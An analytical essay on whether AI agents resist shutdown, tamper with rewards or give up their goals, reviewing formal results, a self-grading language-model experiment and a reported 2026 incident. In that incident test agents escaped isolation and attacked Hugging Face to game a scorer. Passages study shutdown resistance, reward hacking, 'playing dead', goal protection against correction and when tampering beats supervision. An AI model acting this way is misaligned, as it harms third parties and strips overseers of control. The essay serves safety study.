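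Finishing a task therefore leads to shutdown only if the designers add something to the task, such as a penalty for running or an instruction to turn off at the end. Without that, an agent that maximises success has a reason to stay on, and one that only needs to reach a threshold has no preference between staying on and shutting down.

### Trained agents in new situations

Two later papers count goals under assumptions meant to be closer to real training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They show that a similar tendency appears in many retargetable decision procedures, including some that are far from optimal. A procedure is retargetable if changing which outcomes get high rewards changes what it chooses.

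Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training does not pick goals at random. They accept that training rules out many goals, but point out that several usually remain. In the game CoinRun, designers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the designers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

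Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in an entirely new situation, where it can shut down or do something else and can't get back to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so any goal that fits the training data still fits if we swap two of those rewards. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutting down with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives a goal that favours staying on. With n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each group related by these swaps avoid shutdown, so nine states again give at least nine goals in ten.

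In this model, the agent collects the off state's reward only once but can collect a recurring state's reward repeatedly. The swap works if the discounted visits to the recurring state add up to more than 1. Suppose the agent arrives there at its tenth step and stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits add up to about 3.9, so the state counts towards n, but with a factor of 0.5 they add up to less than 0.01, and it doesn't. The proof also requires that no reward is negative, since an agent that expects only penalties may do better by taking one penalty and stopping.

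The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) rejects it with an example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Someone who has never seen an albino snake will probably not steal an unattended one, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Listing more things they could do with the snake, such as scaring children, hardly lowers the chance that they leave it alone. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. If so, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour an unfamiliar one.

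Thorstad is right that n/(n + 1) isn't an estimate for any real system. But the CoinRun agent also learned a general feature of its situation and applied it to a new case, and it was the wrong feature. How well a system generalises to shutdown depends on what its training taught it about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and thinks adding more would improve safety.

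Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, study the opposite case, in which an agent already shuts down and its environment changes slightly. They start with an environment where every near-optimal policy reaches the off state within N steps on average. They call two states similar if the states give similar rewards and lead to similar states. If the new environment is similar enough to the old one and no other state closely resembles the off state, policies that are close enough to optimal will still shut down within N + 1 steps on average.

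The condition about resemblance is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment in which every action that used to lead to the off state now leads to a near-copy of it, which the agent has a tiny chance of leaving at each step. The agent behaves as before, stays inactive for a long time and then becomes active again. It never shuts down, even though the change to the environment can be arbitrarily small. They call this "playing dead". A real counterpart might be a shutdown command that only suspends a program.

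Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees little about what happens before the agent stops, and the agent may resist shutdown for a while. The permitted change may also be extremely small. An environment that shuts the agent down with a probability of one in a million at each step satisfies the definition, with N equal to a million. Under the theorem, the agent keeps a tendency to stop that it already has, whatever its origin. Gunter and colleagues mention the self-terminating agent of Martin and colleagues as one possible starting point, but note that it would shut itself down instead of doing useful work.

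### From useful to likely

Like the robot example, Gallow's argument assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly sampled desires and proves that these are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. This agrees with the robot example, where the robot prefers being off to any single room half the time, but prefers it to all nine rooms only 1 time in 10. Gallow also finds that the agent will tend to make choices that leave it more choices later.

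Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example works because the agent must risk death to get further choices. With an ordinary off switch, it gets them by staying on, so Gallow's result favours staying on. He has shown that survival is not a means to every goal, and that whether it is favoured in a given case depends on which choice leads to more options.

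Another result in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* could favour stopping. Random desires are somewhat more likely to favour plans that leave less to chance. The value of a plan with many possible outcomes is an average, which tends to fall in the middle, whereas a single certain outcome can be the best of all. Gallow remarks that if an agent is highly novel and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. The effect can be modest. In his example with three acts, the chances of being chosen range from 29% to 38%. The effect also competes with the bias towards further choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow told a commenter that he had no idea which would be stronger in the case of plans to seek power.

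*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks an agent's options, so the claim that agents seek power predicts little about what they will choose. The claim is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This objection has less force against predictions about shutdown, because an agent that is off has no options and is easy to rank below one that is on.

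An agent may not pursue survival even if survival would be useful to it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad applies the same distinction to shutdown and adds that an agent may have many goals. Suppose an agent values a delivered coffee at 1 and obeying a shutdown request at 5. The agent will comply with the request even though staying on would help it deliver the coffee. To predict whether an agent will resist shutdown, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has.

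Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent could value survival and still not pursue it if doing so would lead to one. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes it in the strong form needed for the argument about disempowering humanity.

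This criticism succeeds against inferring catastrophe directly from the usefulness of survival, but it is weaker against the more modest expectation that agents will often avoid shutdown. Having more goals protects people only if some of those goals concern people. An agent with five unfinished projects unrelated to people has five reasons to avoid shutdown. Whether real agents have suitable goals is an empirical question that Thorstad does not settle.

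The criticisms also don't give an agent a reason to end itself. If we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should give even odds between any two plans, so we have no grounds to expect it to stop. If the critics are right, fewer agents will be averse to shutdown, but most of the others will be neutral or obedient, and people will still have to turn them off. A prediction of self-termination needs evidence that the agent would lose more by running than it can still gain, or that its goal would be better served without it.

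## Retreat into a self-supplied reward

Even an agent whose goal gives it good reason to keep running might leave the world alone if it found a quicker way to collect its reward. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted this idea as the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It states that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". A blog post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek and contrasts it with Bostrom's hypothetical machine that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. On Bach's view, that machine would see how much work this would take and rewrite itself to stop caring about paperclips.

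Bach offered his claim as a joke, not a proof, and others had made similar jokes before him. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), a clever machine first works out whether it is easier to do its task or get out of it.

The theorem gives a reason to expect safety only if three premises hold. The agent must want the reward signal itself, regardless of what the designers meant it to measure. Seizing the signal must be faster or more reliable than doing the task. Once the agent has the signal, it must have no further reason to affect the world.

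A reward maximiser avoids difficult work only if the difficulty delays the reward, makes it less likely or carries a penalty. A machine that can write a 1 into its own memory at the next step therefore has a strong reason to do that instead of working hundreds of steps for the same reward.

### A program that went idle overnight

Something like this happened with Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb and goals to make interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat's recollection that he would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

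Lenat solved the problem by separating the code that scored Eurisko's work from the code Eurisko could edit. Nothing in the recollection suggests that the program tried to prevent the repair. Eurisko is about the most favourable case for the Lebowski theorem, because it went idle while it was far too weak to resist its programmer.

A more capable agent could tamper at several points between the world and its reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) sorts these by the part the agent changes. The agent can overwrite the reward signal by editing the variable that stores it. It can replace the reward function, for instance by forging an update from its manufacturer. It can also corrupt its observations. For example, a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could short-circuit its cameras so that it sees no crime. Yampolskiy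 adds that an agent could manipulate the people who decide its reward.

An agent that edits a reward variable in its own memory may disturb nothing else, whereas one that manipulates people to get its reward plainly does. How much tampering disturbs therefore depends partly on where designers put the reward. Yampolskiy expects that hiding or encrypting the reward function would work for early systems but fail for superintelligent ones, which could break the protection or get somebody else to do it. Better protection would make tampering rarer, but an agent capable of tampering anyway would have to get past that protection, which could cause more disturbance.

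### Agents that want the signal and agents that reject it

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's inputs that the agent can program as it likes. If one of those inputs is its reward, the agent programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

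The agent may use the box before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r the average reward per step that it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward of 1 per step if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold rises with r but stays below 1 as long as r is below 1. An agent that expects 0.5 per step without the box will use it by the time it is 67% sure of having one, and an agent that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

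Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses. Even an agent without a reward signal can come to rely on it. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes feeds itself the observations that count as success, and an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs feeds itself predictable ones. Of the agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

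Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that would reject some of this tampering. A signal maximiser values a possible future by adding up the discounted rewards it would receive there:

g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

The alternative is to take the reward function R that the agent has now and apply it to h₁, h₂ and so on, the records of everything the agent would have done and observed by each step:

g·R(h₁) + g²·R(h₂) + g³·R(h₃) + …

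Suppose Omohundro's chess robot can either play and win 100 games, or write a million into the register that counts its wins and never play again. A robot that maximises the number in the register will tamper, because a million is more than 100. A robot whose present function counts games it has actually won will play, because it values tampering at zero. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's conclusion that such a robot would work hard to prevent the tampering. He also quotes a version of the argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges it by the values he has before taking it.

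An agent that applies its present reward function to imagined futures can still cheat. Everitt and Hutter point out that the function evaluates only the agent's observations, so the agent can gain by corrupting them. A coffee machine, for example, could hold a photograph of a full cup in front of its own camera. Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. A machine with a good model would predict that the photograph changes the camera's view but leaves the desk empty, so holding it up wouldn't raise the machine's utility.

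In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that this requires an accurate model. He replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and uses it. This is a fair reply about gross errors, but it doesn't address a machine that models pistols, cups and cameras correctly and has a slightly wrong definition of a delivered coffee.

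Yampolskiy reports a consensus among researchers that agents able to predict the consequences of changing themselves will choose not to wirehead, and he disagrees with it. He argues that perfect prediction is impossible. An agent that judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy will still get one in a hundred wrong, and a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second. But few of those decisions need to concern its reward function, and an agent that knows it makes mistakes can leave the function alone. A mistake could also give the agent any number of new goals, few of which would make it idle, so the objection is better evidence that agents' goals may drift than that agents will wirehead.

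Neither kind of agent is purely hypothetical, but current training methods make the signal maximiser easier to build. Many reinforcement learning systems are "model-free", meaning they learn how much reward each action tends to bring without building an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter see no way for such a system to separate imagining a future from scoring it, and they leave open how to build one that can.

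An agent that rejects tampering does not support the Lebowski theorem. A paperclip maximiser of this kind keeps making paperclips. If it also considers that its reward function could change, it has a reason to protect the function from everyone, including designers who want to correct a mistake in it. Making an AI immune to wireheading therefore removes one possible route to withdrawal but does not lead to a safer outcome.

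### What a self-supplied reward leaves to gain

Suppose that an agent does want the signal and has seized it, so that it receives a reward of 1 at every step. It can't raise this reward any further, but it can still lose it. After each step there is a probability p that something ends the supply for good, such as a power failure, worn-out hardware or an owner who notices that the machine has stopped working. If V is the value of the agent's position, then V equals 1 for the present step plus g(1 − p)V for the rest, which gives

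V = 1/(1 − g(1 − p)).

The table shows what the agent gains by cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million per step. The last column gives the longest it would go without reward for that reduction, if the old risk continued until the protection was ready.

| Discount factor g | Value at p = 0.001 | Value at p = 0.000001 | Steps without reward it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 0 |
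| 0.99 | 90.99 | 99.99 | 8 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,901 | about 2,170 |

Whether an agent withdraws quietly depends on how patient it is. An impatient agent gains almost nothing from protection and won't give up a single step of reward for it. Protection can make a patient agent's position almost eleven times as valuable, so it will spend a long time securing its power supply, copying itself or disabling the off switch. As a rule of thumb, the risk matters to the agent when p is at least comparable to 1 − g.

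Impatience keeps an agent quiet only if working on its defences would reduce its reward. Once the agent has fixed its reward at 1, it receives that reward whatever else it does, so it may be able to work on its defences without losing any. In that case, even the gain of 0.09 in the top row is a reason to act, since no other activity offers more. A small penalty for every action would make the agent quiet again, but only if it couldn't remove the penalty when it took over the reward.

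The agent could make itself believe that p is zero, but it has no reason to. It decides what to do using its current estimate of p, and by that estimate a false belief does nothing to keep the power on.

Ring and Orseau reach the same result by a different argument. They let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent has something to lose, and consider a simple case where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. An optimal signal maximiser with a delusion box then gets the maximum reward exactly when its program is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose sole task is to survive. They argue this only for the special case, though they think it has a more general meaning.

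Ring and Orseau also note that a signal maximiser in this position can still watch for threats while it collects its reward, because the box replaces the reward and can leave the rest of the input unchanged. An agent that feeds itself observations of success has a harder choice, because the false observations hide dangers. They suggest that this agent may first look for a safe state and use the box there, and that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Only some of these strategies would look like withdrawal to an outsider.

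Everitt and Hutter imagine a small-scale case in which an automated system administrator earns reward for keeping an office computer network fast and secure. The administrator discovers a variable in memory that exactly matches its reward, and raises it far beyond the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again, which leaves the owners without a working administrator or usable computers.

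This administrator's reward had no upper limit, which creates a separate danger. Yampolskiy warns that such a machine might convert ever more matter into memory to store a larger number. If the reward were capped at 1, a machine that had reached the cap would have nothing left to gain except keeping its reward safe. He also lists the possibility that a machine would subdue or kill people so that nobody could interfere with its reward.

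### Why a learner might come to want the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason to expect advanced agents to end up in this position. Their agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose people press a button to send a coffee machine a reward whenever they like the coffee. One hypothesis is that good coffee earns the reward, and another is that sending the signal does. Both fit everything the machine has seen, and no observation can refute the second, because every reward the machine has observed came with a signal.

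The machine can test which hypothesis is true by pressing the button itself. Suppose honest work brings 0.8 per step, the button would bring 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Working honestly forever is then worth 80, and pressing the button forever is worth 100. If the test fails, the machine loses one step's reward of 0.8 and goes back to work. If it succeeds, the machine gains 20. The test is therefore worthwhile if the machine assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above about 4%. With a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold rises to about 29%.

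Several things have to be true for this to end badly. The agent must think of the hypothesis about the signal and have no strong built-in bias against it. Testing the hypothesis must take little enough effort to be worthwhile. The agent must also have some way to control the signal, and be able to use it even when people try to stop it. A University of Oxford news item on the paper reports the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. The interruption example suggests why a machine with a full reward would still seek more energy. Its risk of losing the reward never quite reaches zero, and more resources may always reduce that risk a little.

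The result depends heavily on the assumption that people can't stop the agent. Suppose they have a 10% chance of catching the coffee machine when it first presses the button, and would then switch it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine has to be about 47% sure of the signal hypothesis before it makes the test, up from 4%. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the test isn't worth making even if the machine is certain, because 80% of 100 is no more than it already gets from honest work. Supervision can therefore deter tampering as long as it works. A much more capable agent may know how to avoid getting caught, which is why Cohen and colleagues' conclusion is about advanced agents.

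Another objection is that trained systems may not want reward at all. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the resulting system need not represent reward, let alone aim at it. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses both whether models aim at reward and the comparison with evolution.

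This objection weakens the Lebowski theorem as much as it weakens Cohen and colleagues' warning. If a trained machine wants good coffee, or something that resembled good coffee during training, it won't seize the reward signal and then threaten people in the office, or seize it and then stop working. Anyone who relies on machines retreating into reward has to assume that they want reward and explain why they wouldn't protect it.

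Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their biggest concerns about each. One is myopia, in which the agent cares only about the near future, as in the top row of the table. The agent could also imitate people, avoid risks, or infer its goal from human behaviour instead of from a reward. Another option is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. Most of these would restrain an agent that wanted its reward signal, and none relies on the agent losing interest in the world.

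### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly let language models judge their own work during training, which gives a model a simple way to supply its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested what happens when two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are trained this way on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence.

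The argument begins with a short proof. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always brings a reward of 1, and that honest actions bring at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that acts honestly loses at least 1 − r at that step and can't make up for it later, because no future beats a reward of 1 at every step. Tampering is therefore better for every discount factor. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper in every state and that nobody can prevent it. This corresponds to p = 0 in the interruption example, and it gives the agent no reason to protect its access to tampering.

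In the experiment, one group of models received rewards based on the true quality of their answers. A second group was rewarded the same way and also graded their own answers, but the grades had no effect on the reward. A third group received the grades they gave themselves as their reward. Since the second and third groups received the same prompts, any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

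On summaries, the models whose grades set their reward graded their own work about 0.92 higher than the scorer did. The models whose grades didn't count graded theirs about 0.55 higher. Some of this inflation in both groups may come from the scorer, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. Both groups had the same scorer, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on this. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the inflation was only about 0.20 for the models whose grades set their reward and almost zero for the others.

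Llama came close to the retreat that Bach joked about. When its own grades set its reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the measured quality of its work stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the version that received accurate rewards. It had mostly abandoned the task. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. A reward that doesn't depend on the quality of the work gives a model no incentive to do the work well or to stop doing it.

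The experiment supports the premise that a system will take an easy reward if training reinforces doing so. It can't test whether the system would then leave the world alone, because the models could only write an answer and a grade. Africa and Ting also caution that larger models may behave differently. A model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

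### Agents that went looking for the scorer

An incident in July 2026 involved far more capable systems with far more room to act. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, and an automated scorer decided whether each agent had passed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why.

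Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents wanted a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

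Bach's tweet describes the start of this quite well. Fooling the scorer was easier than doing the task, so the agents tried that instead. But they couldn't reach the scorer from where they were, and they entered another company's systems while trying to understand it. They became more active after giving up on the task, and they did harm before they had secured any reward.

The incident doesn't show what an agent does once it controls its own reward, because these agents were still trying to gain that control. The test was also about hacking, so breaking into a system was an obvious thing to try. Agents with a different task might have cheated more quietly or reported that the task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues inferred the motive largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove their behaviour.

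Some of the agents' behavior is inconsistent with wanting only their own reward. Many took risks that made them likely to fail their own tasks in order to gather information that would help the others cheat. In a number of cases, an agent crashed or exited its own run in the process. These agents caused their own termination as a means of helping others get past the scorer.

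## Whether reflection could lead an AI to give up its goals

A machine that feeds itself reward still has a goal. According to another popular argument, a sufficiently intelligent machine would examine its goals, find no good reason for them and stop acting on them. Ambler, in *A Sentient AI is More Likely to Commit Suicide Than Genocide*, imagines that Google releases a new AI in 2029. It works for six days, then shuts down in every data centre within four seconds, and does the same again after Google restores it.

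Ambler suggests three motives for quitting. The machine would quickly get bored, it would see how limited its abilities and information are, and it would face an endless life of serving people. He adds that a machine could quit simply by no longer answering requests, whereas exterminating humanity would require access to weapons or other critical systems and a way past every safeguard. He admits that he and everyone else are guessing.

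A machine that can quit easily still needs a reason to do so, and that reason has to come from one of Ambler's three motives. Each motive assumes that the machine has a wish that people have, for novelty, greater ability or freedom. The motives don't apply to a machine without these wishes, and a machine that has them can satisfy them without quitting. If it is bored, it can look for something new, and if it resents its limits or its owner, it can acquire more computers or escape. Ambler's motives therefore give a machine at least as much reason to seek power as to quit.

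In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) claims that evolution gave people an "existence bias", which leads them to do almost anything to prolong their lives, even when this is irrational. He thinks a fully rational superintelligence would not have this bias, so it would have no trouble ending itself if it saw good reasons to, or if it saw no positive reasons to continue.

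Russell's coffee machine has no existence bias, but it still avoids the off switch because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. Reflection would have to overcome that reason as well as any existence bias. The machine might conclude that nothing is worth doing (nihilism), that existing is worse for it than not existing (suffering), or that its operation harms others (conscience).

### Nihilism gives no reason to stop

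Suppose a coffee-making machine decides that neither coffee nor anything else has value. It then assigns zero value to every outcome, including being off, so it has no more reason to shut down than to make coffee. Metzinger's condition, that an agent sees no positive reasons to continue, is therefore not enough to lead to shutdown, because the agent also needs a reason to shut itself down. People in despair may stop working because work is unpleasant, but a machine that considers nothing bad can't have that motive.

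What the machine does next depends on how its program breaks ties. It might carry on as before or choose at random. Random choice favours stopping in the long run, because the off state is the only one the machine can't leave. If one of the ten actions available at each step turns it off, there is an 88% chance that it will stop within 20 steps. If only one action in a million does, stopping will take a million steps on average. The machine may be fairly harmless in the meantime, but only because random actions rarely form a plan.

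Strong doubts need not change the machine's behaviour. Suppose it is 99% sure that nothing matters and gives a 1% chance to the view that coffee does. If nothing matters, all actions are equally good, so only the remaining 1% affects the comparison. If running gives a 90% chance of delivering the cup and being off gives none, the expected value of running is higher by 0.009, where a delivered cup is worth 1 if coffee matters. A machine that weighs its views like this would keep making coffee until it was completely certain of nihilism.

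### Whether intelligence leads to particular goals

The argument also assumes that greater intelligence would lead a machine to question its goals. Bostrom denies this. He argues in his orthogonality thesis that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine can use this skill to work out how to make paperclips, but not to decide whether they are worth making.

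One objection is that a very intelligent machine would come to know what is good and be motivated by that knowledge. Bostrom notes that on David Hume's theory, beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if Hume was wrong, the machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

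A critic could reply that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow. A machine that can reason about every subject should be able to reason about its own goals, and it may be hard to learn everything else about people without also learning ethics. Bostrom can accept this, because a machine that lacked some part of full rationality could still be very powerful. But his thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it refutes the claim that every superintelligence must renounce its goals but doesn't show that few would.

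Bostrom also notes that a digital mind copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives. Presumably it could inherit a capacity for despair too. This is the strongest argument for Ambler's guess, but it depends on how closely the machine resembles a person rather than on how intelligent it is.

The orthogonality thesis, that intelligent agents can have any goal, doesn't settle what those agents will do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin supposes the thesis is true and argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence still needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If no account works, we have one less reason to expect machines to protect themselves, but that isn't a reason to expect them to stop acting.

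### What suffering would have to be like

A machine that suffers could have a reason to prefer being off. It would first need to have unpleasant experiences. Metzinger describes the smallest unit of suffering as a moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. The experience would also have to influence the machine's choices in order to lead it to shut down.

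Negative rewards don't show that either condition holds. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent with only negative rewards seeks death, but the proof treats rewards only as numbers, so it applies equally to a program that feels nothing. A language model's statements that it is in distress aren't conclusive either, because it learned to write from people who describe their own distress.

The expected suffering must also outweigh the machine's other goals. If discomfort has a value of −0.2 per step and work has a value of 0.5 per step, the machine still gains 0.3 per step by continuing.

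Finally, the argument from suffering requires that shutdown be the best relief available. A machine that can rewrite itself might remove the source of its discomfort and go back to work. Metzinger wonders whether the superintelligence he imagines would already have solved the problem of suffering for itself. A machine that couldn't remove its discomfort might demand better treatment or fight whoever was causing it. More capable machines have more alternatives to shutdown, so the argument is weakest for the highly capable machines it is supposed to cover.

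### When the judgement extends to everyone

A machine that decides its own existence is worse than non-existence may apply the same reasoning to others. Metzinger's thought experiment, which explores this possibility, begins with a superintelligence that understands ethics better than people do and fully respects their interests. The superintelligence discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise and almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences. It also finds that the need to relieve suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, and infers that people's own values give priority to reducing suffering.

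In Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence reasons that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence, and concludes that it would be best if no future conscious beings existed on Earth. This is a form of anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad. Metzinger emphasises that he isn't making a prediction and that the premise about suffering may be false. He also describes an alternative in which the superintelligence helps people change their brains so that their lives become worth living.

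Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone. *Introduction: Better never to kill?* discusses a more extreme position, efilism, which raises the question of whether humanity should end all other sentient life before dying out. Anti-natalists of most kinds find this idea abhorrent, but a machine that shared their premises about suffering might not.

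Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that there is a single correct way to teach ethics to a machine. If an AI infers people's values from what they actually choose, it will never conclude that they are biased towards existing. If it infers what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it might conclude this, depending on how its designers told it to resolve inconsistencies. On this view, whether an AI reaches the anti-natalist conclusion depends on its designers' decisions, not on its intelligence.

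Metzinger's superintelligence doesn't begin by shutting itself down, because it can still reduce others' suffering. He predicts that people would immediately declare war on it. In general, an agent that cares about everyone's suffering has a reason to keep running for as long as doing so reduces total suffering. If running causes it 10 units of suffering but lets it prevent 100 units elsewhere, it should continue. An agent that cares only about its own suffering is more likely to shut itself down, but it has no reason to avoid harming people in the process.

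### A conscience needs good values

An AI might also shut down because it concludes that its operation harms people. To do so, it must recognise the harm, consider it bad and give it more weight than its task. A paperclip maximiser might understand that its factory is poisoning a town and carry on, because the town's welfare isn't part of its goal. Only AIs whose values are already largely good would therefore shut down for this reason, and those aren't the ones that people most need to stop.

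Even a machine with good values would rarely need to shut down. A coffee machine that learns its coffee is burning people can serve it cooler. Shutdown makes sense only if the machine can't prevent the harm while running, for example because thieves have stolen it and control what it does, or because it has discovered that its own judgement is unreliable. The machine must also expect shutdown to reduce the total harm. If it does 10 units of harm a day and its owner would replace it with a machine that does 15, shutting down makes things worse.

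If moral truths exist and motivate anyone who understands them, a machine might come to act on them even if it did not start with good values. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers a world in which any sufficiently capable AI adopts universal moral principles. He expects this world to be safe if those principles match human values. But an AI in this world would end itself only if the principles required it, and an AI that could do a lot of good would more likely conclude that it should keep operating.

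### Why an agent would protect its goals

Nihilism requires an agent to give up goals it still has. Bostrom argues that agents have a reason not to do this, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He considers keeping these goals in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a copy can usefully replace the agent only if it has the same goals.

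In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove when this reasoning holds. In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it was designed to evaluate the future.

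Suppose that the agent averages a score of 0.5 per step when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care about winning, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows how three designs would compare the options.

| Design | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming its choices won't change | 5 | 5 |
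| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how its choices will change | 5 | 1 |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can change their own goals. A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by whatever goal it will have at the time, so it rewrites its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. An ignorant agent judges outcomes by its current goal but doesn't consider how changing itself would affect its later actions, so it has no preference about such changes and might alter or damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current goal but does consider those effects, so it is the only one of the three with a reason to keep its goal. An AI therefore won't necessarily protect its goals just because it is intelligent.

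The hedonistic agent comes closest to a mind that has stopped striving, since it is satisfied with everything that happens. If it also gives being off the perfect score of 1, it has no reason to avoid being shut down. If being off scores nothing, it has a reason to survive so that it can keep getting the perfect score. Everitt and colleagues mention both outcomes but leave open exactly when each would occur, and they warn that an agent that cares only about survival could be hard to stop.

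The realistic agent resists changes to its utility function even when the function contains no mistake. If its designers intend the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning this.

However, an agent can end itself without giving up its goal. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered a very large reward for modifying itself so that it can never choose an action again. Ring and Orseau examined how different self-modifying agents would respond. If the rest of the agent's run is worth 80 and the offer is worth 100, a reward maximiser accepts. If it is only 70% sure that the offer is genuine, accepting is worth 70 and it declines. An agent that accepts does so because the offer is worth more reward than continuing, so its goal has not changed.

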